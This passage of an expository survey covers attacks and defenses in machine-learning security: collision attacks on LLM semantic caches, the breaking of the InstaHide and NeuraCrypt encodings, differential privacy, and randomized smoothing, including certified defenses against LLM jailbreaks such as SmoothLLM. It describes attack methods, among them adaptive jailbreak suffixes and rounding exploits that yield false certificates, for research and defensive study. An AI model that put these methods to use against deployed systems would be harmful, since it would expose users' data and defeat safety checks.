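Zhang and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in semantic caching. A cache needs locality to reuse answers, while collision resistance needs the avalanche effect, so improving one harms the other. The attack became less successful as they raised the similarity threshold from 0.75 to 0.90, but a stricter threshold also rejects more useful matches.

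They support the argument with a lower bound on the share of cache hits that are wrong:

Pr[wrong, given a hit] ≥ 1 − Pr[reuse would be right] / Pr[hit].

Suppose 50 of every 100 queries hit the cache, but reusing a stored answer would be right for only 40 of the 100. Then at most 40 of the 50 hits can be right, so at least 10 of them, or 20 percent, are wrong.

The bound is correct, but it concerns ordinary queries and doesn't model an attacker. It would also hold for any rule that decides when to reuse an answer, with or without embeddings. If only 30 of the 100 queries hit the cache, the formula gives 1 − 40/30, which is negative, so all the hits could be right. An attacker might still be able to find collisions in that cache. The evidence that attackers can find collisions comes from the experiments.

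Caches set to avoid wrong answers often operate where the bound is uninformative. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that right and wrong matches have heavily overlapping similarity scores, so no single threshold separates them. A method called vCache instead estimates, for each stored query, how likely a match is to be right. According to *MVR-cache* (2026), vCache guarantees under mild assumptions that answers are right with at least a chosen probability. In tests described in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), vCache and a newer method reused answers for 0.4 to 17 percent of queries when the error limit was 1 percent. But vCache learns from past queries how similarity relates to correctness, and an attacker writes queries for which that relation doesn't hold.

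Locality conflicts with the avalanche effect, but a hash can be collision resistant without a full avalanche effect. Suppose a system splits a file in two, hashes each half separately with a good cryptographic hash, and joins the results. Changing the first half of the file doesn't affect the second half of the output, yet any collision in the combined hash would also give a collision in the cryptographic hash.

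A hash that gives similar inputs similar values doesn't have to make unlike inputs collide. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hash that is just the image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Two images with the same hash share the same coarse pattern, though they may differ in detail. Cryptographers have built hashes with security proofs that preserve closeness under exactly defined distances, such as the number of bits in which two strings differ.

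Nobody has precisely defined when two photographs look alike, as NeuralHash would need, or when two questions mean the same thing, as a semantic cache would need, so developers train a network to approximate the definition from examples. Attackers look for inputs where the approximation is wrong, as they do with adversarial examples. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider it a hard open problem to design an image hash that resists attackers who know how it works.

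A cache can add a second check after the embeddings match. It can ask a language model whether the stored answer fits the new query, but this adds a model call to many requests and loses much of the saving. *LaCache* (2026) presents a defense that uses less computation, comparing the embeddings of the responses' opening words as well as those of the queries. In the paper's tests, this reduced successful collisions to near zero and kept most ordinary hits. However, the tested attacks targeted only the query embeddings, and an adaptive attacker would try to match both.

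The simplest protection is to give each user a separate cache. An attacker's stored answers then never reach anyone else, even if collisions are easy to find. But users can no longer reuse answers to each other's queries, so the company has to run the model more often and store many near-identical answers.

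## Encoding private training data instead of encrypting it

A separate cache for each user works because the system can answer a question without other users' data. But training a model often requires more data than any one owner has. For example, several hospitals might want to train a shared model on their X-rays without showing one another their patients' scans. Ordinary encryption would hide the scans, but a training program can't learn from well-encrypted data. Some researchers have therefore tried to encode images so that people can't recognize them but a program can still learn from them.

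### How InstaHide disguises an image

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a scheme that treats an image as a list of pixel values, some positive and some negative. To encode one private image, the owner takes three steps:

1. Pick k − 1 other images at random. In the version the researchers considered more secure, one of these is also private and the rest come from a large public collection such as ImageNet.
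2. Draw k random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the k images pixel by pixel. Average the labels of the private images in the same way.
3. For each pixel value, flip the sign with probability one half.

The owner re-encodes every image with new random choices on each training pass through the data. With k = 6, a classifier trained on encoded CIFAR-10 photographs was 89.8 percent accurate, compared with 94.8 percent after ordinary training. Encoding made training less than 5 percent slower.

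### The argument from cryptography

Huang and colleagues call the random images and sign flips a "one-time secret key" because the owner never reuses them. The name recalls the one-time pad, a cipher that adds a new, truly random bit to each bit of a message, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the message from the result. The researchers noted that adding a random bit is mathematically equivalent to flipping a sign at random.

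They also estimated how much computation an attack would take. With about 10^7 public images to choose from, trying every combination would take about 10^14 steps for k = 4 and 10^28 for k = 6, or roughly 47 and 93 bits of security. Guessing the sign flips looked even harder, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values and therefore 2^3,072 possible sets of flips.

InstaHide's designers argued that the search has no shortcut by relating it to a problem they regarded as hard, finding which k vectors in a long list add up to a given total. But the argument covers only the worst case, in which an "image" can be any list of numbers. Carlini (2020) objects in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* that it shows only that some datasets are hard to recover, not that ordinary photographs are. A cryptographic reduction has to cover the keys and messages that people use.

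### Undoing the sign flips

An example with three pixels shows why the attacker doesn't need to guess the sign flips. Suppose the private image is (0.8, −0.6, 0.2) and the owner mixes it in equal parts with (0.4, 0.2, −0.8). The average is (0.6, −0.2, −0.3). The owner then flips the first and third signs and publishes (−0.6, −0.2, 0.3).

The attacker takes absolute values and gets (0.6, 0.2, 0.3). All eight possible sets of flips lead to this result, so the flips hide only the three signs. The owner could have given the same protection by publishing the absolute values, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Carlini shows how little protection this is with a photograph of a cat that looks like noise after random sign flips, but whose absolute values clearly show a cat.

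Flipping the signs of pixel values doesn't change their magnitudes, so the comparison with the one-time pad fails. It would hold if every pixel value were 1 or −1, because the sign would then be the whole message.

### Undoing the mixing

The attacker still has to separate the mixed images. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, could do this because the owner encodes each private image many times. After taking absolute values, they trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contained the same private image, and it was right 91 percent of the time. They used it to compare every pair of encodings and group the encodings by private image.

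Within a group, one private image appears in every encoding while the others vary. Averaging the encodings therefore strengthens the shared image and blurs the rest. To get a sharper result, the researchers searched for the set of private images that best fit all the encodings at once. They could read most of the mixing weights from the published labels, which the owner had mixed in the same proportions.

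Huang and colleagues had published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 secret images with k = 6. The attack recovered recognizable versions of all 100. The challenge's web page, *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), lists an average similarity score of 0.90 for the attack's best version, where 1 means identical. It took 12 hours on a GPU, including training the network, and two hours on an ordinary processor. Carlini put the cost of renting the GPU at under $20, although the scheme's estimated security was 93 bits.

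Increasing k, which mixes in more public images, made this attack work better because the unwanted images averaged out more evenly. This differs from a good cipher, which becomes harder to break with a longer key.

The challenge may also have contained more encodings than an attacker needs. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020) describes an earlier algorithm for the simplified case in which every pixel is an independent random value. If the owner mixes n private images in pairs, on the order of n^(4/3) encodings are enough for this algorithm to recover one of them. For 100 images, that is about 460, up to a constant factor. A better algorithm might need fewer.

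Carlini and colleagues found a second attack, which exploited a programming mistake. The challenge's sign flips came from a standard random number generator that was not designed for security, and a few of the generator's outputs are enough to work out all the others. The attack recovered the signs, which would have been impossible if the owner had published only absolute values. Morris and Thompson had described a similar flaw in a password generator in 1979.

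### The reply from InstaHide's designers

Huang and colleagues accepted that the attack worked on their challenge but doubted it would work in realistic settings. The attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, and it needs several encodings of each image. They also considered the challenge unusually demanding because it gave attackers the encodings. They expected people to use InstaHide mainly in federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model.

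The last point weakens their security argument. They had reasoned that federated learning with InstaHide was safe because even an attacker with all the encodings couldn't recover the images. Once attackers could recover them, the safety of federated learning needed a separate argument. Carlini and colleagues also built an attack that works on a single encoding if the attacker has the public images. In a test with k = 4 and 9,900 public images, the attack identified all three images mixed with the private one in 69 percent of cases.

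Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that the original attack failed if the owner also varied each image before encoding it, for example by shifting it slightly. They devised another attack that worked despite this variation.

The InstaHide paper now includes a disclaimer that the scheme was not meant to be as strong as RSA, a standard encryption method. Carlini complains that the disclaimer appeared only after the scheme was broken. InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000 according to Princeton, about a month after the attack became public. Its designers told Carlini that the prize committee had known about the attack.

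### NeuraCrypt and its ideal version

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) offers a definition of privacy. A hospital passes each X-ray through a neural network whose secret random weights work like a key. The network transforms the image in small patches, which the hospital shuffles and publishes with the diagnosis. Models trained on the encoded X-rays diagnosed diseases about as well as models trained on the originals.

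Yala and colleagues proved that an ideal version would be perfectly private, meaning that an encoded X-ray would reveal nothing about the original except its diagnosis. The ideal encoder secretly replaces each possible image with a randomly chosen one that has the same label. A hospital can't build this encoder because doing so would require knowing every possible image and its label. The researchers stated that the proof did not cover their actual network, and they published two challenges to test that network.

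In the first challenge, attackers had to match a set of X-rays to their encodings, which were given in a different order. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine. They started with a network that was right about 70 percent of the time when judging whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together. Combining these judgments over whole images matched about 2 percent of the X-rays. They used those matches to work out how the hospital had shuffled the patches, which raised the share to about 50 percent and then to 100. They could also reconstruct the secret network.

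NeuraCrypt's designers replied that this attack was unrealistic, because someone who already has all the original X-rays doesn't need to attack the encodings. Their second challenge, in which attackers had only encodings and similar public X-rays, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues answered that standard security games for encryption let the attacker choose the messages, and that any patient can get a copy of their own scan. They agreed that their attack didn't work with encodings alone. But a hospital can't take back encoded X-rays it has published, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose the patients.

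### Why useful encodings reveal so much

Neither scheme had a definition of privacy that applied to the system people would use. Differential privacy is one such definition. It limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular record was in the data, so an attack that does better than the limit refutes the claim that a system is differentially private. InstaHide's designers called their scheme private without defining the term, and only their challenge gave attackers a clear target. NeuraCrypt did have a definition, but it applied to an encoder that nobody could build.

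The designers also had to explain how an encoding could hide an image and still be useful for training a program. If a program can learn from encodings to tell cats from dogs, each encoding reveals which animal it shows. The same encodings may also let a program learn whether a picture was taken outdoors, or at night. If an attacker could read 20 unrelated yes-or-no properties from an encoding, those answers could distinguish about a million images. In their work on InstaHide, Carlini and colleagues proved that when programs can learn many unrelated properties from the encodings, an attacker can use those properties to tell which of two images an encoding came from.

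An encoder could avoid this by preserving only the label, as NeuraCrypt's ideal version does. But Carlini and colleagues proved that anyone with such an encoder could use two labeled examples to extract an almost perfect classifier from it. A hospital that could build the encoder would therefore already have the diagnostic model it wanted others to train. The proof does not rule out encodings with weaker guarantees.

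### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptographers can also let outsiders work on hidden data by hiding the results from them too. InstaHide is named after an early example, instance hiding. Suppose a hospital wants two servers to multiply a secret number by 3 without learning the number. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The secret is 4, and the hospital picks a random number, 9. It sends 4 + 9 = 13, or 2, to the first server, which returns 6. It sends 9 to the second, which returns 27, or 5. The hospital subtracts 5 from 6 and gets 1, which is correct because 3 × 4 = 12, or 1.

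Neither server can learn anything about the secret unless they combine their numbers, because each receives a number that is equally likely whatever the secret is. The random number acts as a one-time pad for the whole value, not just its sign. Secure multiparty computation extends this idea to almost any calculation by several parties. Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read.

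These methods come with cryptographic proofs, but training a neural network takes an enormous number of such calculations. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that cryptographic methods slowed training by orders of magnitude, and Yala and colleagues considered homomorphic encryption too slow to be practical for modern models. Yala and colleagues also thought they didn't need to hide everything, since they intended to publish the diagnoses.

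Encrypted training also protects the data only until someone uses the finished model. Carlini and colleagues point out that a protocol could output all the training data and still meet the definition of secure computation, which requires only that participants learn nothing beyond the agreed output. Protecting people from what the model reveals requires a different definition.

### Differential privacy

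The security standard for encryption is too strict for encoded training data. Carlini and colleagues proved that for any encoding or training method that learns accurately from n records, an attacker can find two datasets that differ in one record and tell them apart with an advantage of at least about 1/(3n) over random guessing. An advantage of 1/(3n) is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, but it is small. With 1,000 records, it means guessing correctly about 50.03 percent of the time.

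Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, allows a limited advantage and measures it. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In machine learning, the output is the trained model. The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and δ is roughly the chance that this limit fails.

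Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company used a particular record to train a model, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ignoring δ, differential privacy guarantees that studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The odds can therefore rise to 2.72 to 1 (about 73 percent) at ε = 1, and to 2,981 to 1 (about 99.97 percent) at ε = 8. The guarantee at ε = 8 rules out very little, though real attackers may learn much less than it allows.

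In differential privacy, as in a security game, the attacker tries to tell two cases apart. The definition allows the attacker to know every other record and have unlimited computing power. The proof doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, and it covers every possible dataset, unlike InstaHide's worst-case argument.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually train a neural network with this guarantee by changing how each record affects the weights. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each record in a batch and adjusts the weights using the average gradient. The private version adds two steps.

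First, the program clips each record's gradient by shrinking it to a fixed limit if it is longer. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No record can then move the sum of the gradients by more than 1. Second, the program adds enough random noise to the sum to mask any one record's contribution. The developers calculate how much each training step could reveal and combine these amounts into a total ε and δ.

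The noise added for differential privacy makes the model less accurate. In a 2020 comparison by Huang and colleagues, a differentially private classifier correctly classified 72.0 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 89.8 percent for InstaHide. Larger batches reduce this loss of accuracy because more records share the same noise.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, for 100,000 steps on very large batches of about 518,000 text sequences each (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At ε = 2, an attacker who is 50 percent sure that a sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88 percent sure, and one who is 1 percent sure at most about 7 percent.

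The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The last column comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Factual accuracy on science topics |
|---|---|---|---|
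| VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | 51.8 | 11.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 71.3 | 39.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 51.1 | 6.0 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses an older design and training recipe.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had memorized some text.

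### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but it does not hide the training data from the company that trains the model. With differential privacy alone, hospitals that pool their scans would still have to show them to whoever runs the training. Applying it only during fine-tuning leaves the data from earlier training unprotected. Outsiders can't confirm the privacy parameter ε from the weights, so they have to trust the developer or audit the training.

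The definition also allows a model to learn facts about groups. If a model learns from medical records that smokers often get lung cancer, it reveals something about every smoker, including those whose records were not in the training data. Removing any one record would hardly change what the model learned, so this does not count as a breach.

The guarantee is weaker for a secret that appears in many records. Changing one record can multiply the odds by e^ε, so changing m records can multiply them by e^(mε). If someone's medical condition appears in four of VaultGemma's sequences, the limit for all four together is that of ε = 8, and a 50 percent suspicion can rise to 99.97 percent. A single document about the condition could be enough. Sinha and colleagues note that their training data could include the same document up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as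 separate records.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi consider the result of Google's memorization test consistent with differential privacy's guarantee for single records, but argue that the test probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorize.

Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates before training, though a search for identical text won't find the same fact in different words. They can also define a record as everything about one person, which protects that person however often they appear. But this usually requires more noise, and developers often can't tell which passages of web text are about the same person.

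## Randomized smoothing and what its certificate proves

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. Researchers used the same mathematics to limit how much a classifier's answer can depend on a small change to an image. The method, now called randomized smoothing, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. Its certificate guarantees mathematically that the answer stays the same for every image within a stated distance of the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaced the differential privacy argument with a stronger one, and many later methods build on its theorem.

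### From noisy votes to a radius

The owner can start with any classifier, which Cohen and colleagues call the base classifier. To certify its answer for one image, the owner takes five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the labels.
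3. Take the most common label as the answer.
4. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9 percent.
5. If p is above one half, report the label with a certified radius of R = σ × Φ^−1(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

The function Φ^−1 converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. About 84 percent of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its middle, so Φ^−1(0.84) is about 1.

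The radius is a distance between images, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can change a single value from 0 to 1, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat". This doesn't prove that every possible noisy copy would. If each noisy copy had probability p of getting that label, the chance that all n copies got it would be p^n. At 99.9 percent confidence, the lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/n).

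| Noisy copies, all labeled "cat" | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 2.41 |

The radius grows slowly even when the vote is unanimous, and it shrinks quickly when the vote is split. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

### Why the theorem holds

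The smoothed classifier is the one that always returns the base classifier's most likely label under noise. Suppose the base classifier gives noisy copies of an image the label A with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ^−1(pA) − Φ^−1(pB)).

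In practice, owners usually set pB to 1 − pA, which gives the simpler formula in step 5.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. When an attacker changes the image, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The owner knows that the base classifier labels at least a fraction pA of the old cloud "cat", and wants to be sure that it labels more than half of the new cloud "cat". Nobody knows which points get that label, so the proof assumes the worst possible arrangement.

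In the worst arrangement, the "cat" points are common in the old cloud and as rare as possible in the new one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with "cat" on the side away from the change and another label on the other side.

If pA is 84 percent, this boundary lies one standard deviation, σ, from the center of the old cloud. If the attacker moves the center by less than σ, the center stays on the "cat" side, and more than half of the new cloud is still "cat". At a distance of exactly σ the vote is tied, so the certified radius is σ. Any real base classifier does at least as well as the worst one.

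The worst case also shows that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the base classifier. For any larger change, some base classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

### Accuracy and cost on photographs

The certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that distance. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet in 2019:

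| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. At the time, no other kind of certified defense had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

Accuracy has since improved, largely because researchers put a denoiser, a program that removes most of the noise, in front of the base classifier. The theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the denoiser can count as part of that classifier. In 2022 Carlini and several colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, as the denoiser and reached 71 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5.

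Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that such denoisers misjudge the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the most damaging of these errors and set new records on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead chooses a noise level for each image, so it does not have to favor either small or large distances for all images.

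Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a GPU to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. Getting the smoothed classifier's answer without a radius requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12 percent of the images. An attacker can make this happen more often by moving an image close to the edge of the certified region, where the vote is nearly tied. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes how to certify images almost ten times faster by calculating how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the model.

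### How the guarantee differs from a cryptographic one

The certificate is stronger than most cryptographic proofs in one respect, because it doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. It holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the weights, the training data and the noise level, so the owner has no key to protect. The randomness in the random ensemble of keyed classifiers, by contrast, protected the model mainly by disrupting the attacker's search.

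A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness, which testing can't do. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even an adaptive white-box attack gives only an upper bound, since a better attack may exist.

The confidence level is weak by cryptographic standards. At 99.9 percent, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong because of unlucky noise, a chance of about 2^−10. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses and that lowering the error rate would take many more noisy copies. But with unanimous votes, reducing the chance of error to 2^−128 takes only about 13 times as many copies for the same radius. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by using networks whose output provably can't change faster than a set rate, and it extends this approach to models with a billion weights.

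A more serious limit is that each certificate covers only small changes to one image, whereas a security proof for a cipher covers every message. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. If an attacker spreads a change of total distance 1.9 evenly over all of them, each value changes by about 0.005, or just over one of the 255 steps of brightness. Tests of other defenses often let the attacker change every value by about 3 percent of its range, which on such a photograph is a total distance of about 12.

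Images in CIFAR-10 are much smaller, so the same 3 percent change to every pixel is a distance of only about 1.7. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with certified accuracy of 18 percent at a distance of 1.5 and 11 percent at 2.0. Adversarial training kept 47 percent accuracy under the 3 percent limit, but only against attacks that someone has tried. The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because Gaussian noise suits a limit on total distance better than a limit on each pixel.

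### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that the answer won't change within a certain radius of the input, but the answer may be wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label 75 percent of the time. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies that label to a radius of about 0.34 around every image.

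An attacker can exploit this by making a change too large for the certificate to cover. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a stop sign until the smoothed classifier confidently labels it a speed limit sign. The classifier's owner, who sees only the altered photograph, may get a certificate that no change smaller than 0.6 would alter that label. If the attacker changed the photograph by less than 0.6, the original would have had the same label. But the owner doesn't know how large the change was and can't tell from the certificate whether an attack took place.

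Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified region and search only outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people the owner trusts with the model. Publishing a radius doesn't weaken the guarantee inside it.

The theorem is consistent with all of this, but people can misuse it, especially by reading "certified" as "correct" or "not attacked". Researchers who develop certificates can reply that their published accuracy figures count only correct answers, so the 49 percent in Cohen and colleagues' table excludes certified mistakes. Testers can exclude those mistakes because they know the right labels, which the owner of a deployed system usually doesn't.

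Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that any certified improvement makes a model safer, even if not completely secure. But they worry that owners who believe they have a guarantee will neglect other protections, and they call the likely result "security theater".

### Attackers who make larger changes

Real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make changes that people couldn't notice, and found no convincing example (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*).

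Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the result to see the fight. Spammers design images from scratch instead of slightly altering an ordinary one. Malware writers can rewrite as much code as they like if the program still works. Researchers often use a subtly altered stop sign as an example, but an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and signs also get knocked down by accident, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

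Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture 224 pixels high is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting the boundary by one pixel turns 224 pixels from white to black, which changes 672 color values by 1 each. Few people would see the difference, but the distance between the two pictures is √672, or about 26, nearly 14 times the radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify at σ = 0.5.

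This criticism also concerns how the theorem is used, not whether it is true. One reply is that an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a system that fails on small changes isn't secure either. On this view, certifying small changes is necessary but not sufficient. Another reply is that researchers can choose a distance measure that suits the attack. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of changes, and Cullen and colleagues point to later certificates based on edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. But the system's owner still has to know in advance what kinds of change an attacker will make.

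### What smoothing certifies for language models

Choosing a distance is even harder for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise makes sense for pixel values but not for tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary with no meaningful values in between. Researchers therefore have to change both the noise and the theorem.

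SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, changes characters instead. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. The certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working when at least k of its characters change. From this assumption, one can calculate the probability a that a randomly altered copy doesn't jailbreak the model. The probability that at least half of the copies resist is then

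Σ C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and a = 0.8, the defense works 99.4 percent of the time. If the suffix is sturdier than assumed and a is only 0.4, it works 37 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single altered copy.

In the SmoothLLM certificate, k counts the characters that the defense changes, whereas the certificate for images limits what the attacker changes. The SmoothLLM certificate therefore covers only suffixes fragile enough to fail under the defense's changes, whatever their length, and gives no guarantee against an attacker who finds a sturdier one.

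*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds. In tests with GCG suffixes and with PAIR, an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed rather than dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and estimates the probability of failure from the measured attacks. The resulting numbers are more realistic but depend on known attacks, whereas a certificate for images also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

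*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of smoothing defenses for language models and proposes one that needs no access to the model's weights. In the paper's tests, this defense was effective against both established and adaptive attacks.

For models that accept pictures as well as text, researchers can again use distances between images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies such models against jailbreaks hidden in a picture, but the certificate covers only changes to the picture, so an attacker can still rewrite the text. Standard smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies and the model must generate a full answer for each one. The paper therefore studies how much of the certified radius remains with fewer copies.

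### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of most calculations. Voráček and Hein exploited this rounding to build a classifier that receives a false certificate. It takes a single pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and outputs "1" if the result equals the original value. With exact arithmetic, it would always output "1".

On a computer, noisy versions of the value 210/255 always or almost always pass this test. Noisy versions of the value 0 pass only 46 percent of the time, because rounding destroys some of their last digits. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the usual procedure certifies the output "1" to a radius of 1.9 around 210/255. But the smoothed classifier outputs "0" at the value 0, which is only 0.82 away.

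The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that the procedure certifies as correct within a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to pass a robustness test on images it knows in advance, much as some carmakers programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test.

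In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked models that nobody had designed to fail. They first found the direction in which a small change would alter the label, then tried many nearly identical changes just inside the certified radius. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a change of size 333.6087764918924 altered the label.

For simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits, which have exact certificates without sampling, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24 percent of the images. Some of these successes came from rounding when measuring the attacker's change. When Jin and colleagues counted only changes certain to be inside the radius, the highest rate was 0.16 percent.

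The attack succeeded against randomized smoothing on up to 21.11 percent of the images with 100 noisy copies and up to 4.79 percent with 10,000, both far above the permitted error rate of 0.1 percent. But these figures may overstate the effect of rounding, because the attack tried 1,000 changes per image and one unlucky vote was enough for it to succeed. More copies reduce unlucky votes but not rounding errors, so the sharp drop suggests that sampling caused many of the failures. Jin and colleagues left the relation between sampling and rounding errors to future work.

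These attacks exploit flaws in the implementation of the theorem, and engineers can repair those flaws. Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up so that the true value always lies between them. The owner then reports the lower limit of the radius. For randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50 percent to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius instead is unreliable, because rounding errors can grow with the model's size.

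Voráček and Hein repair smoothing by rounding each noisy image to whole steps of brightness and drawing the noise from a table of precisely calculated probabilities. The one-pixel classifier then gets a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the value 0. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. The accuracy figures hardly changed, which suggests that rounding errors had not noticeably inflated the certificates of the ordinary image classifiers they tested.

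### A tampered source of noise

Smoothing also depends on the noise having the right distribution. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the noise generator. The generator turns each block of 64 random bits into one noise value, and one of the bits sets its sign. In their most effective attack, they changed this bit so that the noise was never negative. The base classifier then received only brightened copies of the image, so the vote did not reflect what would happen if an attacker darkened it.

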